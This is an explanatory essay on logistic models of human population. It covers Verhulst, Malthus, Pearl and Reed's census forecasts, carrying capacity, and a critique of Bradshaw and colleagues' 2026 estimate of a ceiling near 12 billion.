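# Does Human Population Follow a Logistic Curve? Carrying Capacity, Fertility Decline and Malthusian Limits in the Long Run

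## What do the logistic curve, carrying capacity and Malthusian limits mean?

The logistic curve is an S-shaped growth path. A population that follows it multiplies freely while it is small, grows more slowly as it fills its surroundings, and levels off at a ceiling that ecologists call the carrying capacity. A Malthusian limit, named after the English clergyman and economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), is the population size at which scarce resources hold births and deaths equal, so extra output ends up supporting more people and makes nobody richer for long. The world now has more than eight billion people, and its population growth rate has been falling since the 1960s.

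The future path of population is much less clear. Population might level off. It might peak and then shrink for centuries because people have fewer children than it takes to replace themselves. Or growth might pick up again and continue until resources run short and incomes fall to subsistence, the income at which a population just replaces itself (which need not mean hunger). Population figures up to the present are compatible with all three.

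### From exponential growth to the logistic equation

Write N for the number of people and r for the growth rate per head, which is births minus deaths in a year, divided by the size of the population. If r never changes, growth is exponential:

dN/dt = rN, which gives N(t) = N₀e^(rt)

Here N₀ is the starting number and t is time in years. The population doubles every 0.69/r years, or about every 70 years at a growth rate of 1%. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst explained the intuition in an 1845 memoir, which Shulman (1997) translates in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*. If 1,000 people become 2,000 in 25 years, there is no reason why those 2,000 should not become 4,000 in the next 25. His example was the United States, where the census count rose from 3.9 million in 1790 to 17.1 million in 1840, growing by a factor of about 2.1 every 25 years. He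 thought such growth was exceptional and required a technically advanced people with a vast, fertile territory available to them. In Europe, he saw the growth rate per head falling.

He wanted an equation for the slowdown that begins once farmers have occupied the good land. An infinite number of formulas would do, as he admitted, and he chose the simplest, in which every additional person lowers the growth rate per head by the same amount. In modern notation:

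dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

In this equation, r is the starting growth rate per head, when the territory is nearly empty, and K is the population ceiling. Verhulst named the curve "logistic" and then used it to forecast national populations.

The equation looks awkward to solve, but a short note titled *Verhulst's logistic curve* gives a neat route. Let R = (K − N)/N, which is the number of vacant places per person already present. A line of algebra turns the logistic equation into dR/dt = −rR, so the vacancies per person simply decay at the constant rate r. Converting back to N gives the S-curve:

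N(t) = K / (1 + R₀e^(−rt)), where R₀ = (K − N₀)/N₀

Two features distinguish the logistic curve from other S-shaped curves. The growth rate per head, r − (r/K)N, falls in a straight line as the population N rises and reaches zero at K. The number of people added per year, which is N times that rate, peaks when the population is exactly half of K.

Imagine an island with room for 10,000 people, where 1,000 settlers arrive and r is 4% a year.

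| Year | Population | Growth rate per head | People added per year | Population if growth had stayed exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.6% | 36 | 1,000 |
| 27 | 2,500 | 3.0% | 75 | 3,000 |
| 55 | 5,000 | 2.0% | 100 | 9,000 |
| 82 | 7,500 | 1.0% | 75 | 27,000 |
| 110 | 9,000 | 0.4% | 36 | 81,000 |

The growth rate per head falls from the first year, when the island is still far from full. The number of people added each year rises until year 55 and then falls in the same pattern, which makes the curve symmetrical about its midpoint. When the population is a tenth of K, the growth rate per head is still nine-tenths of its maximum, so early growth is hard to tell from growth with no limit, and early data reveal little about the value of K.

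### What the equation takes for granted

The logistic model treats carrying capacity, K, as a constant, so it leaves out changes such as people draining a marsh, inventing a fertiliser or ruining the soil. In *Population Growth and Regulation*, an ecology textbook chapter, Fisher lists this as the model's unrealistic assumption even for animals, since droughts, winters and fires change what a habitat can support from year to year.

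In the logistic curve, growth responds to crowding immediately, because this year's growth depends only on this year's numbers. If the islanders' growth depended instead on how crowded the island was 25 years earlier, it would still be positive when they first numbered 10,000, because the earlier figure was lower, and the population would overshoot. Real populations often overshoot. Yeast in a test tube follows a smooth S-shaped curve, but the sheep and harbour seals in Fisher rise above the ceiling for a while, fall below it and keep fluctuating. Human growth also responds with a delay, because a population with many young adults keeps growing for decades after couples start having smaller families.

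The logistic model gives everyone the same intrinsic growth rate, r, so no family or community has persistently more children than another. If some groups in a real population do, and their children also have larger families, average fertility rises as their share of the population grows, even if population size (N) and carrying capacity (K) stay constant.

The last assumption is that crowding itself slows growth. Ecologists call this density dependence, meaning that a population's size or density causes changes in its own birth or death rates. For humans, this assumption matters more than the others, because the growth rate per head can fall for reasons unrelated to population size.

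### How K came to be "carrying capacity"

Verhulst never used the phrase "carrying capacity." Sayre, in *The Genesis, History, and Limits of Carrying Capacity*, traces it to the 1840s, when governments were working out how to tax steamships whose boilers and fuel took up much of the hull. By the 1880s writers on Australia and New Zealand were using it for the number of livestock that land could feed. The American conservationist Aldo Leopold then brought it into game management. In his 1933 textbook, he distinguished carrying capacity, a property of a particular stretch of range that varied from one to the next, from a "saturation point," a maximum density characteristic of a species. He was not sure that many species had a saturation point.

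In a 1953 textbook, the ecologist Eugene Odum used "carrying capacity" as the name for K in the logistic equation. He drew largely on laboratory populations such as fruit flies and flour beetles, and he noted that K is the upper level only if the environment does not change greatly.

"Carrying capacity" therefore now means both the height at which a curve flattens out and the largest population that an environment can support indefinitely. The two are the same for beetles in a jar whose food the experimenter keeps replenishing, but they may differ for people. The number of people an environment can support also has no definite value until someone specifies the technology, the level of consumption and the institutions. Leopold remarked in 1941 that European settlers had raised America's capacity for human beings with their tools. Sayre thinks the problem goes back to the term's origin in shipping.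 A fixed, ideal number suits a ship, whose builders decide what it will hold, but it suits systems less well the larger and more variable they are.

### Malthus and the two checks

Malthus published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* anonymously in 1798, as an answer to writers who believed in the perfectibility of society. He argued that an unrestrained population doubles every 25 years, while food could at best double in the first 25 years and then grow by the same amount in each later 25-year period. Shulman has students work through the arithmetic, starting with 7 million people and enough food for 7 million. After a century there are 112 million people and food for 35 million. After 225 years there are 3,584 million people and food for 70 million, which is Malthus's ratio of 512 to 10.

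The sums are a proof by absurdity, because those unfed millions could never exist. The British statistician Udny Yule complained in 1925 that such a proof shows only that people in a confined area can't go on multiplying geometrically, and leaves open what path they follow instead. The history blog ACOUP, in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but denies that the premises describe much of history. Malthus took his growth rate from an unusually fast episode, and before modern times populations grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a new technique often intervened before they reached the limit.

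The more durable part of the essay is its account of what holds population down. Malthus sorted the causes into positive checks, which raise deaths, and preventive checks, which lower births. He set them out most fully in later editions. The 1807 *Essay on Population* lists famine, war and epidemics among the positive checks, but also hard labour, bad nursing of children and life in large towns. The main preventive check is delayed marriage by people who foresee trouble supporting a family. Malthus calls lack of food the "ultimate" check, but says that except in actual famine it acts only indirectly, through customs and diseases that scarcity brings on.

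The 1798 edition of *An Essay on the Principle of Population* allowed for delayed marriage but counted every check on population as a form of misery or vice. That was hard to reconcile with an objection from the philosopher William Godwin, whom the essay had criticised, that labourers in civilised countries lived well above the bare minimum. In the preface to the second edition, Malthus recognised a check that was neither misery nor vice. He called it moral restraint, meaning postponing marriage from prudence and living chastely in the meantime. He also held that checks that limit births and checks that raise deaths vary inversely. Where people marry late, mortality can be low, and where disease kills many, couples have little reason to delay marriage.

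A population can therefore stop growing because births fall or because deaths rise, and the S-curve can be identical in both cases because the logistic equation contains only the difference between births and deaths. Suppose the island's birth rate is 5.5% a year and its death rate 1.5% while it is nearly empty, which gives the r of 4%. At 10,000 people the two rates have to be equal. If crowding affects only births, the birth rate falls to 1.5%. Life expectancy in an unchanging population is one divided by the death rate, so the islanders live about 67 years on average. If crowding affects only deaths, the death rate rises to 5.5% and life expectancy is about 18 years.

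This is also why subsistence need not mean hunger. In a society where people will not marry without a decent house and a steady wage, births fall to match deaths while incomes are still fairly comfortable. Economists have since turned the idea into a formal model of equilibrium. Malthus expected populations to approach that equilibrium in cycles rather than smoothly. In his example, a population grows from 11 million to 11.5 million before the food supply does, so wages fall, food prices rise and marriage becomes harder to afford. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to cultivate new land, which raises the limit. Food catches up, the restraints on population loosen and the cycle starts again.

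### Fertility and the demographic transition

Two measures of fertility are easy to confuse. The total fertility rate is the number of children a hypothetical woman would have if she lived through the age-specific birth rates of a single year. Cohort fertility is the average number of children that women of one birth cohort have had by the end of their childbearing years. The two can differ for a long time. If women who will each have two children start having them at 30 instead of 25, the total fertility rate falls below two during the shift and then recovers, while cohort fertility stays at two. Cohort fertility is the more reliable figure, but it is complete only once a cohort has passed its mid-forties or so.

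Replacement fertility is the average number of children per woman that keeps a population constant without migration. Where mortality is low, it is about 2.1. It is slightly above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and a few girls die before they can have children. Replacement fertility rises with mortality. If half of all girls died young, women would need to average more than four children.

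The demographic transition is the historical shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, and the population grows very fast until birth rates fall too. Malthus was writing in Britain as the gap between the two rates began to open. According to ACOUP, this makes his 25-year doubling time a bad guide to the long run. So far, every society that has gone through the transition has done so only once.

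### Three claims inside one sentence

People who say that human population follows a logistic curve may mean that its path is S-shaped, that scarce resources cause its growth to slow, or that it will stay level once growth stops. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The curve's shape is the easiest part of the logistic model to check. If a population follows the curve, its growth rate per head falls in a straight line when plotted against population size. Yule concluded that a population whose percentage growth rate is steadily rising cannot be on a single logistic curve, whatever it does later. A good fit is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Odum warned, many equations produce an S-shaped curve.

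It is harder to show what causes the growth rate to fall. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, who rediscovered Verhulst's equation at Johns Hopkins University in 1920, opened their paper by conceding that no curve fitted to census data can by itself reveal the law behind the growth. Odum wanted evidence that the factors in the equation were controlling the population before anyone compared the equation with data. In humans, the demographic transition is a rival explanation. During the transition, the growth rate per head falls while the population rises, just as in the island table, and this can happen even as food per person increases each decade. To show that resources cause the bend, one would need evidence beyond the downward slope that crowding is lowering births or raising deaths.

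In the logistic equation, feedback keeps the population level. With 12,000 people on the island, the growth rate per head is −0.8%, so the population falls back towards 10,000, and a population below 10,000 grows towards it. Real scarcity doesn't always produce this stability. On the Kaibab plateau in Arizona, deer multiplied after officials banned hunting and exterminated the wolves, and then their numbers dropped abruptly, though Sayre notes that the extent and causes of the crash are disputed. If births fall for reasons unrelated to crowding, the feedback may be missing, and fertility need not stop falling at 2.1 births per woman. If it stays at 1.5, each generation is less than three-quarters the size of the one before, and the curve that had looked like an S turns downward.

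## How well have logistic forecasts of population done?

Since the 1830s, several researchers have fitted logistic curves to census counts to estimate a population ceiling. Actual populations later passed nearly every ceiling they published. Some of their forecasts for a few decades ahead were much better, so the method can extend a trend for a while even when its ceiling is badly wrong.

### Verhulst's two ceilings for Belgium

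Verhulst was never sure that he had found the right equation. Delmas (2004) recounts in *Pierre-François Verhulst et la loi logistique de la population* that in 1838 he tried four ways of slowing exponential growth, subtracting a quantity that rose with the square, the cube or the fourth power of the population, or with its logarithm. All four gave similar results, so he kept the simplest, the square, which produces the logistic curve. Kint, Constales and Vanderbauwhede point out in *Pierre-François Verhulst's Final Triumph* that he had only about twenty years of figures to compare with his calculations.

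In 1845 Verhulst used Belgium's population in 1815, 1830 and 1845 to estimate its ceiling at 6.6 million. A similar calculation gave 40 million for France. Both estimates were conditional on laws and customs not changing noticeably. The logistic equation has three unknown constants (the growth rate r, the ceiling K and the starting population), so it can be fitted exactly to three such population figures whenever growth per head is slowing, and a perfect match was therefore no evidence for the equation.

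In 1847 Verhulst changed his equation. In the 1845 version, growth per head fell in proportion to the surplus population, meaning the people added since good land began to run short. In the new version, it fell in proportion to the surplus as a share of the whole population. Under the new equation, the gap between Belgium's population and its ceiling shrinks by about 0.75% a year. The change of equation raised the ceiling by 43%, to 9.4 million.

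Belgium's population passed 6.6 million around 1900 and 9.4 million in the 1960s, and is now more than 11 million. France has well over 60 million people. The revised equation was closer for Belgium, but Verhulst had no strong reason to prefer it based on the data available in 1847.

### Pearl and Reed on the United States

Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed had 13 census counts, from 1790 to 1910. They assumed that the yearly increase was proportional both to the population and to the country's unused capacity to support people, which leads to Verhulst's equation. In the passages that Shulman reprints, they called it "the height of presumption" to predict a population accurately a thousand years ahead. But they thought that a real law of growth should give a rough figure even for that date, if no cataclysm intervened.

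Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, give the equation in its final form, with the population in millions and x as the number of years since 1780:

N = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32e^(−0.03133x))

Pearl and Reed's curve has a ceiling of just over 197 million. It passes exactly through the counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910, and misses the other ten by at most 3.3%. This is a better test than Verhulst's, because those ten counts could have fallen far from the curve. However, the curve's midpoint is in 1914, four years after the last census they used, so every count came from the first half of the S-curve.

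The curve did well at first. It was 1.6% too high for 1920 and within about 0.3% for 1930. Kint and colleagues report that Pearl had already compared the curve, "in a modest way", with Kepler's law of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases. For 1940 it was 3.7% too high, so Pearl, Reed and Joseph Kish fitted a second curve to all 16 census counts and got a ceiling of 184 million. In their paper, published five days after Pearl died, they declined to say which curve would be more accurate for 1950 and hoped to settle the matter when that census came in.

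| Year | First curve (ceiling 197 million) | Second curve (ceiling 184 million) | Census count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122.4 | 120.1 | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 132.8 | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | about 151 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | about 179 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | about 281 |
| 2020 | 190.3 | 178.8 | about 331 |

(Figures are in millions. Counts from 1960 onwards include Alaska and Hawaii, which add less than 1%.)

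The second curve was fitted to three more censuses than the first, but its forecast was less accurate. It was about 5% too low ten years after its last data point, while the first was only about 1.5% too low in 1950, 40 years after its last data point. The US population passed the ceilings of both curves in the 1960s.

Pearl also estimated a ceiling of 2 billion for the world, which the population had passed by 1930, according to the science magazine Nautilus. The logistic curve was a poor choice from the start, because the world's growth rate per head kept rising until around 1970. Yule had pointed out that such a rise cannot happen on a single logistic curve.

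### What critics said at the time

The most damaging criticism came from the statistician Ronald Fisher, commenting on a paper by Pearl at the 1927 World Population Conference in Geneva. Delmas quotes his verdict, "failure of the logistic". Fisher thought the curve was admirable for filling in the years between censuses, and even for short-range prediction, if the forecaster knew nothing else of importance. But forecasters of human populations do know something else, because censuses record people's ages.

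Two countries can have the same population and recent growth, but one may have many more girls about to reach childbearing age. Their births over the next twenty years will differ, and a curve fitted only to total population can't account for this. Fisher said that considering people's ages could lead to very different conclusions from those of the logistic curve, and he gave Britain as an example. By the end of the 1930s, forecasters usually projected births, deaths and migration separately.

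That method has had bad failures too. In 1951 the United Nations forecast a world population of between 2.98 and 3.64 billion for 1980, and the actual figure was about 4.45 billion. Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel cite this case in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model* (1996) and judge that demographic predictions tend to go astray after about 20 years. By that standard Pearl and Reed's first curve did well for four decades, although the ceiling it predicted was wrong.

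Migration also complicates logistic forecasts. Net migration accounted for about a third of American population growth in the two decades before the First World War, according to *The Population of the United States, 1790-1920*. Pearl and Reed took immigration into account and expected it to fall as the country filled up. But it also depended on conditions in Europe and on American law. Congress imposed quotas in the 1920s and relaxed them in 1965, and neither decision is evidence of how many people American land could feed.

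Pearl and his colleagues answered such criticism by saying that a population would stay on its curve only if the climatic, geological, biological, economic and social conditions of its growth did not change seriously. If they did, Pearl and his colleagues would calculate a new curve. This proviso is reasonable but very broad. Economic and social conditions always change over a century, so a forecaster can explain any failure afterwards, and the theory no longer rules out much.

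### Why the ceiling is so hard to see in advance

Even if conditions never change and a population really does follow a logistic curve, estimating K early is very difficult. Suppose two forecasters are studying a country that starts with 1 million people. Anna thinks K is 50 million and r is 3.00% a year, while Ben thinks K is 100 million and r is 2.88%.

| Year | Anna's curve (K = 50 million) | Ben's curve (K = 100 million) |
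|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 80 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 120 | 21.4 | 24.2 |
| 160 | 35.6 | 50.3 |
| 200 | 44.6 | 76.2 |

The two curves stay within about 2.5% of each other for 80 years, even though one ceiling is twice the other. Census errors can easily hide a gap of that size. Pearl and colleagues thought their own 3.7% miss in 1940 was perhaps of the same order as the error in the census count. But by year 200, Ben's figure is 70% higher than Anna's.

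This is because K is the population at which the straight line of growth per head reaches zero, and early censuses cover only the top of that line. The forecaster estimates the slope from that short stretch and extends the line far beyond it, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate of K by tens of millions of people. While the population is small, Ben's slightly lower r offsets his higher K.

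American censuses show the same problem when a logistic curve is drawn exactly through three counts, as Verhulst did for Belgium. With counts 30 years apart, the figures that Pearl and his colleagues list for 1790, 1820 and 1850 give a ceiling of 431 million. Those for 1800, 1830 and 1860 give no ceiling, because growth per head rose slightly over that period. The sets ending in 1870, 1880 and 1890 give ceilings of 313 million, 179 million and 134 million. A forecaster in 1890 could have defended any of these ceilings, depending on which censuses they used.

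After that the estimates settle down. The sets that end in 1900, 1910, 1920 and 1930 give 202, 198, 196 and 204 million. The data therefore gave a fairly stable estimate of K by Pearl and Reed's time, so their error was not simply due to an unlucky choice of dates. The country still went on to add well over 100 million people beyond that estimate. More data can make the estimate more stable, but it can't prevent forecast errors caused by later changes in births, deaths and migration, such as the baby boom after the Second World War and the later rise in immigration.

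### Successive waves

One response is to let a new logistic curve begin before the old one has levelled off. Yule suggested in 1925 that a country might move from a slow cycle to a faster one when it began to industrialise. Pearl and Reed had a similar idea, which *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* describes as a sequence of logistic curves, with each new curve taking over well before the population reaches the previous plateau.

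Marchetti and colleagues revived the approach in 1996. They argued that the logistic curve suits most animals because their niche, meaning their resources and surroundings, stays the same size, whereas humans expand theirs by inventing things. For England they added two logistic curves. The first, centred on 1540, levels off at 5 million, which they take to be the limit under medieval technology. The second, centred on 1892, adds 48 million during the industrial era. For Japan, a population of 33 million under the Tokugawa shoguns, who largely shut out Western technology, gains a further 103 million after the country opened up in the 1860s.

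These fits describe the past well, but they are weak evidence about its causes. Each extra wave adds three constants, and enough waves can fit almost any rising curve. For the United States, Marchetti and his colleagues used four waves and then drew a larger logistic curve through their midpoints, which gave a limit of around 390 million in about 2100. They said equally good alternative fits existed and called the exercise "acrobatic". The timing of the waves in England and Japan suggests that technology mattered, but the demographic transition would also produce a single large wave, whether or not resources were short.

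Events since 1996 support this caution. The two English waves add up to a limit of 53 million, but England had more than 56 million people at the 2021 census. The Japanese waves add up to 136 million, but Japan's population peaked at about 128 million around 2008 and has been shrinking since. In the logistic model, a population below K should grow, so Japan's decline is a different kind of failure from England's, where the limit was too low. The Japanese are having too few children to replace themselves, and a shortage of room or food doesn't explain why.

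Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel concluded that technology keeps moving the limits, by a factor of about ten in England and four in Japan, and that this is probably the main obstacle to predicting how large humanity will become. They did not offer the waves as a reliable way to forecast. They couldn't say whether the future held runaway growth or a slow decline, because nobody had found a way to predict fertility over long periods. Some later models make K depend on population size, but they still need a rule for how K changes.

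### What a jar of beetles has that a country lacks

The logistic curve has worked best for small organisms in containers, such as yeast in a test tube or flour beetles in a jar. The container is closed, so only births and deaths change the population. The experimenter fixes the container's size and controls the food. Unlike people, the organisms do not learn to farm or choose how many offspring to have.

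The experimenter can also watch the whole curve. Yeast can go from a few cells to a plateau in a day or so, and K can then be measured instead of forecast. If the plateau is in doubt, the experiment can be repeated. To test whether food sets the limit, the experimenter can double the supply and see whether the plateau rises. None of this is possible with a national population. The Belgian curve of 1845 would have taken more than a century to flatten, and in that time the country industrialised, went through two world wars and shifted from large families to small ones.

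Fixed conditions matter even for microbes. Marchetti and his colleagues give the example of bacteria that evolve an enzyme for digesting something in their broth that they could not use before. The population then starts to climb again from the old plateau, or even before reaching it. Populations such as the sheep and seals mentioned earlier also fluctuate around their ceilings, so even when an animal population has clearly reached its limit, an ecologist may get a different value of K depending on which years they average.

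## Does the slowdown since the 1960s show that carrying capacity is near?

The world's population growth rate peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963 and has since fallen to about 0.8%, while the population has risen from 3.2 billion to 8.3 billion. The logistic equation predicts that growth per head slows in this way as numbers rise. If the human population follows this equation, extending the trend to the point where growth stops gives an estimate of the Earth's carrying capacity.

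Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues did this in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (*Environmental Research Letters*, March 2026). Corey Bradshaw is an ecologist at Flinders University in Australia, and his co-authors included Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*.

### A line that reaches zero at 12 billion

Bradshaw and his colleagues used annual estimates of world population from 1800 to 2023 to plot each year's growth rate against population size. They found three phases.

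From 1800 to 1949, the population growth rate rose by 0.33 to 0.46 percentage points with each additional billion people. Ecologists call this facilitation. *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026), a post on Bradshaw's own blog, ConservationBytes, attributes it to larger populations bringing more innovation and energy use, which supported further growth. Between 1950 and 1961 there was no clear relationship between population size and growth rate. From 1962, the growth rate fell by 0.23 to 0.25 points with each additional billion. A straight line accounts for 95% of the variation in growth rates in this last phase (R² = 0.952), compared with 49% in the first.

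With N in billions, the line since 1962 is roughly:

growth rate per head = 0.0285 − 0.0024N

The line that Bradshaw and his colleagues fitted to the population growth rate reaches zero at 11.66 to 12.40 billion people, which they expect between 2067 and 2076. Allowing for 1% errors in the population figures widens the range to 11.59 to 13.36 billion. They also fitted separate lines to seven world regions, and the regional ceilings add up to between 10.9 and 14.9 billion.

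Bradshaw and his coauthors don't think the Earth could support 12 billion people indefinitely. That figure is their estimate of the population at which births and deaths would balance, and they argue that people can reach it only by running down fossil fuels and other stocks. They estimate the sustainable number at about 2.5 billion. Bradshaw adds in a blog post that they are not predicting a sudden collapse.

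### How well does the curve fit?

A logistic curve with a maximum growth rate of 2.85% and a K of 12 billion, starting at 1 billion people in 1800, reaches 7.3 billion by 1900 and today's population by about 1910. The actual population in 1900 was roughly 1.65 billion. Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) dates the first billion to 1805 and the second to about 120 years later. Running the curve backwards from 1962 gives only about 40 million people in 1800, which is far too few.

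Bradshaw and his colleagues fitted this line only to the years since 1962 and never claimed that it described the nineteenth century. But r and K are constants in the logistic equation, so if the curve holds from 1962 onwards, something must have changed them around then. The equation doesn't explain what that was or rule out another change.

Since 1962 the same curve has tracked the total closely. It gives 4.40 billion for the start of 1980, against an actual 4.41 billion, and 8.04 billion for the start of 2024, against 8.13 billion. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* includes a similar line for 1966 to 2023, with a ceiling of about 12.4 billion, but reports that the logistic formula with these values does not reproduce the population's path. That seems to be wrong for the recent period, because a curve with those values that starts from the 1966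 population gives 8.04 billion for 2023, when the actual figure was 8.06 billion.

Totals are an easy test, though, because most of the people who will be alive next year are alive already, and the number of people added each year is a harder one. On a logistic curve, that number has a single peak, when the population is half of K. The UN's figures, listed by year in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), have two peaks. The world added 93.7 million people in 1990, when the population was 5.33 billion, and 91.3 million in 2012, when it was 7.20 billion. The first peak would put K at about 10.7 billion and the second at about 14.4 billion. Bradshaw's line puts the peak at about 6 billion people, with some 86 million added in a year. The world passed 6 billion around the middle of 1998, but in 1999 it added 81.9 million, the smallest increase of any year from 1981 to 2018.

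The growth rate has fallen in steps. It was 1.80% in 1975 and still 1.76% in 1990, although the population had grown by 1.25 billion, or almost a third. Over the next nine years it dropped to 1.35% while the population grew by less than 800 million, and then it hardly changed until 2012. If crowding were the main cause, it would be strange for the larger increase to slow growth so little and the smaller one so much. Age structure, which the logistic curve ignores, is a more likely reason for the steps, because people born in years with many births have their own children 20 to 30 years later.

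The starting date is also less clear-cut than the paper suggests. China's great famine pushed world growth down to 1.6% in 1960, and the recovery raised it to its 1963 peak. Apart from this dip and rebound, growth stayed close to 2% from 1954 to 1972. A regression that begins in 1962 starts near the top of the rebound, which makes the switch look more abrupt than it was.

### Where the figure of 2.5 billion comes from

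Bradshaw and his colleagues estimated the sustainable population in two ways. In one, they took the fastest growth rate of the facilitation phase, 1.1% in 1929–30, and gave the corresponding population as about 2.47 billion. But the world had only about 2 billion people then. The UN's figure for 1 January 1950, when the phase ended, is 2.47 billion, so they appear to have used the population at the end of the phase.

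It is hard to see why either number should be sustainable, because a population's growth rate tells us little about whether its soils, water and climate can support it for centuries. Growth was also much faster after 1950, and choosing the fastest year in the whole record would give 3.2 billion. The paper's abstract describes 2.5 billion as the maximum that the logistic model predicts from the facilitation phase, but the line for that phase slopes upwards, so it predicts no maximum.

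The other method uses the ecological footprint, which compares what people take from nature with what nature can regenerate. By this measure humanity now uses 1.7 Earths. Bradshaw and his colleagues set a target of half an Earth, and 8 billion × 0.5 ÷ 1.7 gives 2.35 billion people. A target of one Earth would give 4.7 billion.

They describe 2.47 billion as close to another estimate, of 3.3 billion people who could all live in economic comfort. That estimate is a third higher, and it depends on what counts as comfort. The claim in the paper's title, that humanity has already passed a sustainable level, therefore depends on the footprint accounts, and the growth line neither strengthens nor weakens it.

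### Population and the calendar rose together

Because the population has grown every year since 1962, each population size since then belongs to exactly one date, and a graph of growth against population is a graph of growth against time with the horizontal axis stretched. The line on Bradshaw's graph would slope down even if growth had slowed only because of better contraception, or only because more girls went to school. Economists call this an identification problem, because different causes would produce the same data and so the data can't show which one was at work.

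The calendar year predicts the growth rate as well as population size does. A straight line fitted to the UN's growth rates for 1962 to 2023 against the year has an R² of 0.954. It falls to zero in about 2070, within the 2067 to 2076 range that Bradshaw and his colleagues gave for their ceiling. Growth on their own logistic curve never falls to zero, because a logistic population approaches K without reaching it. Continued from 2024, the curve gives only 10.5 to 10.8 billion people in those years, and does not come within 1% of 12 billion until about 2160.

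Other researchers have described the same slowdown with different rules. In *Effect of decreasing population growth-rate on deforestation and population sustainability*, Aquino and Bologna (2021) model the growth rate as shrinking by about 1.7% of its value each year since 1960. *Verhulst-type equation* suggests that growth may shrink by a fixed proportion, about 14%, for each billion people added. The table applies four such rules to the population at the start of 2024, 8.13 billion.

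| Rule for the growth rate | 2070 | 2100 | 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by the same amount per billion people added (logistic, K = 12 billion) | 10.6 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| Falls by the same amount every year | 10.1 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| Shrinks by 1.7% of its value every year | 10.7 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Shrinks by 14% of its value per billion people added | 11.7 | 13.6 | 16.3 |

(Figures are in billions.)

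All four rules roughly match the past sixty years, but under one the population levels off, under another it halves by 2150, and under the last it never stops growing. A shrinking carrying capacity can also be made to fit. Bystroff (2021), in *Footprints to singularity*, attributes the gap between the earlier accelerating growth and the population since 1970 to environmental damage, and suggests that carrying capacity might already be back at its 1965 level and that population might soon peak. The UN estimates that the world is still adding nearly 69 million people a year and expects the population to peak only in the 2080s.

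### The rival explanation

Five years before Bradshaw's paper, Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021) drew a similar graph in *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*. Their graph, which started in 10,000 BC, also showed growth rising with population until the 1960s and falling afterwards, and the line levelled off at 10 to 12 billion. But they attributed the turn to people's control over their own fertility. Medicine and sanitation had cut child deaths, so parents no longer needed many births, and new contraceptives gave women more control. Women were also moving into many kinds of paid work, and jobs increasingly required education, which encouraged them to have children later.

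Lehman and his colleagues supported this by comparing countries with at least 10 million people. Fertility was below replacement in none of the countries where people averaged less than seven years of education, and in all but one of those where they averaged more than 11. They therefore thought the world's population could fall well below the level at which their line flattened out.

Fertility is lowest in rich, well-educated countries, which is difficult to reconcile with scarcity. If shortages of food or land were holding births down, one would expect the people best protected from them to have the most children. Scarcity may work in some subtler way, but Bradshaw and his colleagues acknowledge that absolute poverty and child mortality have declined and that people are mostly living longer. Their main counterexample is a rise of about 30% in undernutrition between 2017 and 2021, which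 came decades after the slowdown began.

### Haubrock's comment and the reply

P. J. Haubrock published a critical comment on Bradshaw's paper in the same journal. Bradshaw and colleagues answer seven of its objections in *Reply to comment on 'Global human population has surpassed Earth's sustainable carrying capacity'* (July 2026). According to their summary, Haubrock's main objection was that the demographic transition would produce the same fall in growth without any ecological limit.

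They answer that the demographic transition describes the decline in births and deaths but doesn't explain what makes fertility fall, and that growth need not slow at all if births and deaths decline together. They add that the transition gives no reason to expect growth to fall in a nearly straight line as population rises for decades. Their examples are the Indian state of Kerala, where the total fertility rate was already about 1.8 in 1991 despite modest incomes, and Saudi Arabia, where it averaged about 5.8 between 1980 and 2000 despite high incomes.

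These examples count against the idea that income alone drives fertility, but they don't help to show that crowding does. Kerala is densely populated and Saudi Arabia is mostly empty desert, which fits a crowding story. But the reply itself attributes Kerala's decline to widespread education, public health services and the empowerment of women, the kinds of causes Lehman and his colleagues had in mind. The near-straight line isn't evidence for crowding either, since the line against calendar years is equally straight.

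The reply's strongest argument is that social and ecological causes aren't mutually exclusive. Feedback from population size can work through institutions, perceptions, the cost of raising children or fear of conflict, without a famine. That is reasonable, and China may be an example. In Bradshaw's analysis, growth fell more steeply as population rose in China than in any of the seven regions, and for decades the government limited births partly because it feared overpopulation. But if every cause of smaller families counts as feedback, "feedback" means only that growth fell while numbers rose, which is no reason to expect growth to reach zero at 12 billion or stay there. *Reinterpreting the Carrying Capacity in the Logistic Model for Human Populations* (2025), a preprint about eight countries whose growth looks logistic, avoids this problem by treating the plateau as a socio-economic value.

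Haubrock also objected to fitting a fixed curve to a changing system. Bradshaw and his colleagues reply that such curves only summarise the net effect of many causes, and that the relationship has held for more than sixty years. They accept that new technology or climate change could break it. The line is therefore a reasonable summary of the past but a weak basis for estimating the limit.

They answer the objection that world population is a poor proxy for density by arguing that many countries lack reliable local counts and that trade exposes almost every country to global shortages. They also point to their regional results, but the timing of these fits poorly with the crowding explanation. Growth began to fall as population rose by about the early 1960s in Europe and North America, Latin America, and eastern Asia. In central and southern Asia it did so only after 1975, although that region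 was several times more densely populated than Latin America. Sub-Saharan Africa followed in 2010. The paper found that growth fell faster in regions with higher incomes and lower fertility, which one would also expect from the spread of the demographic transition.

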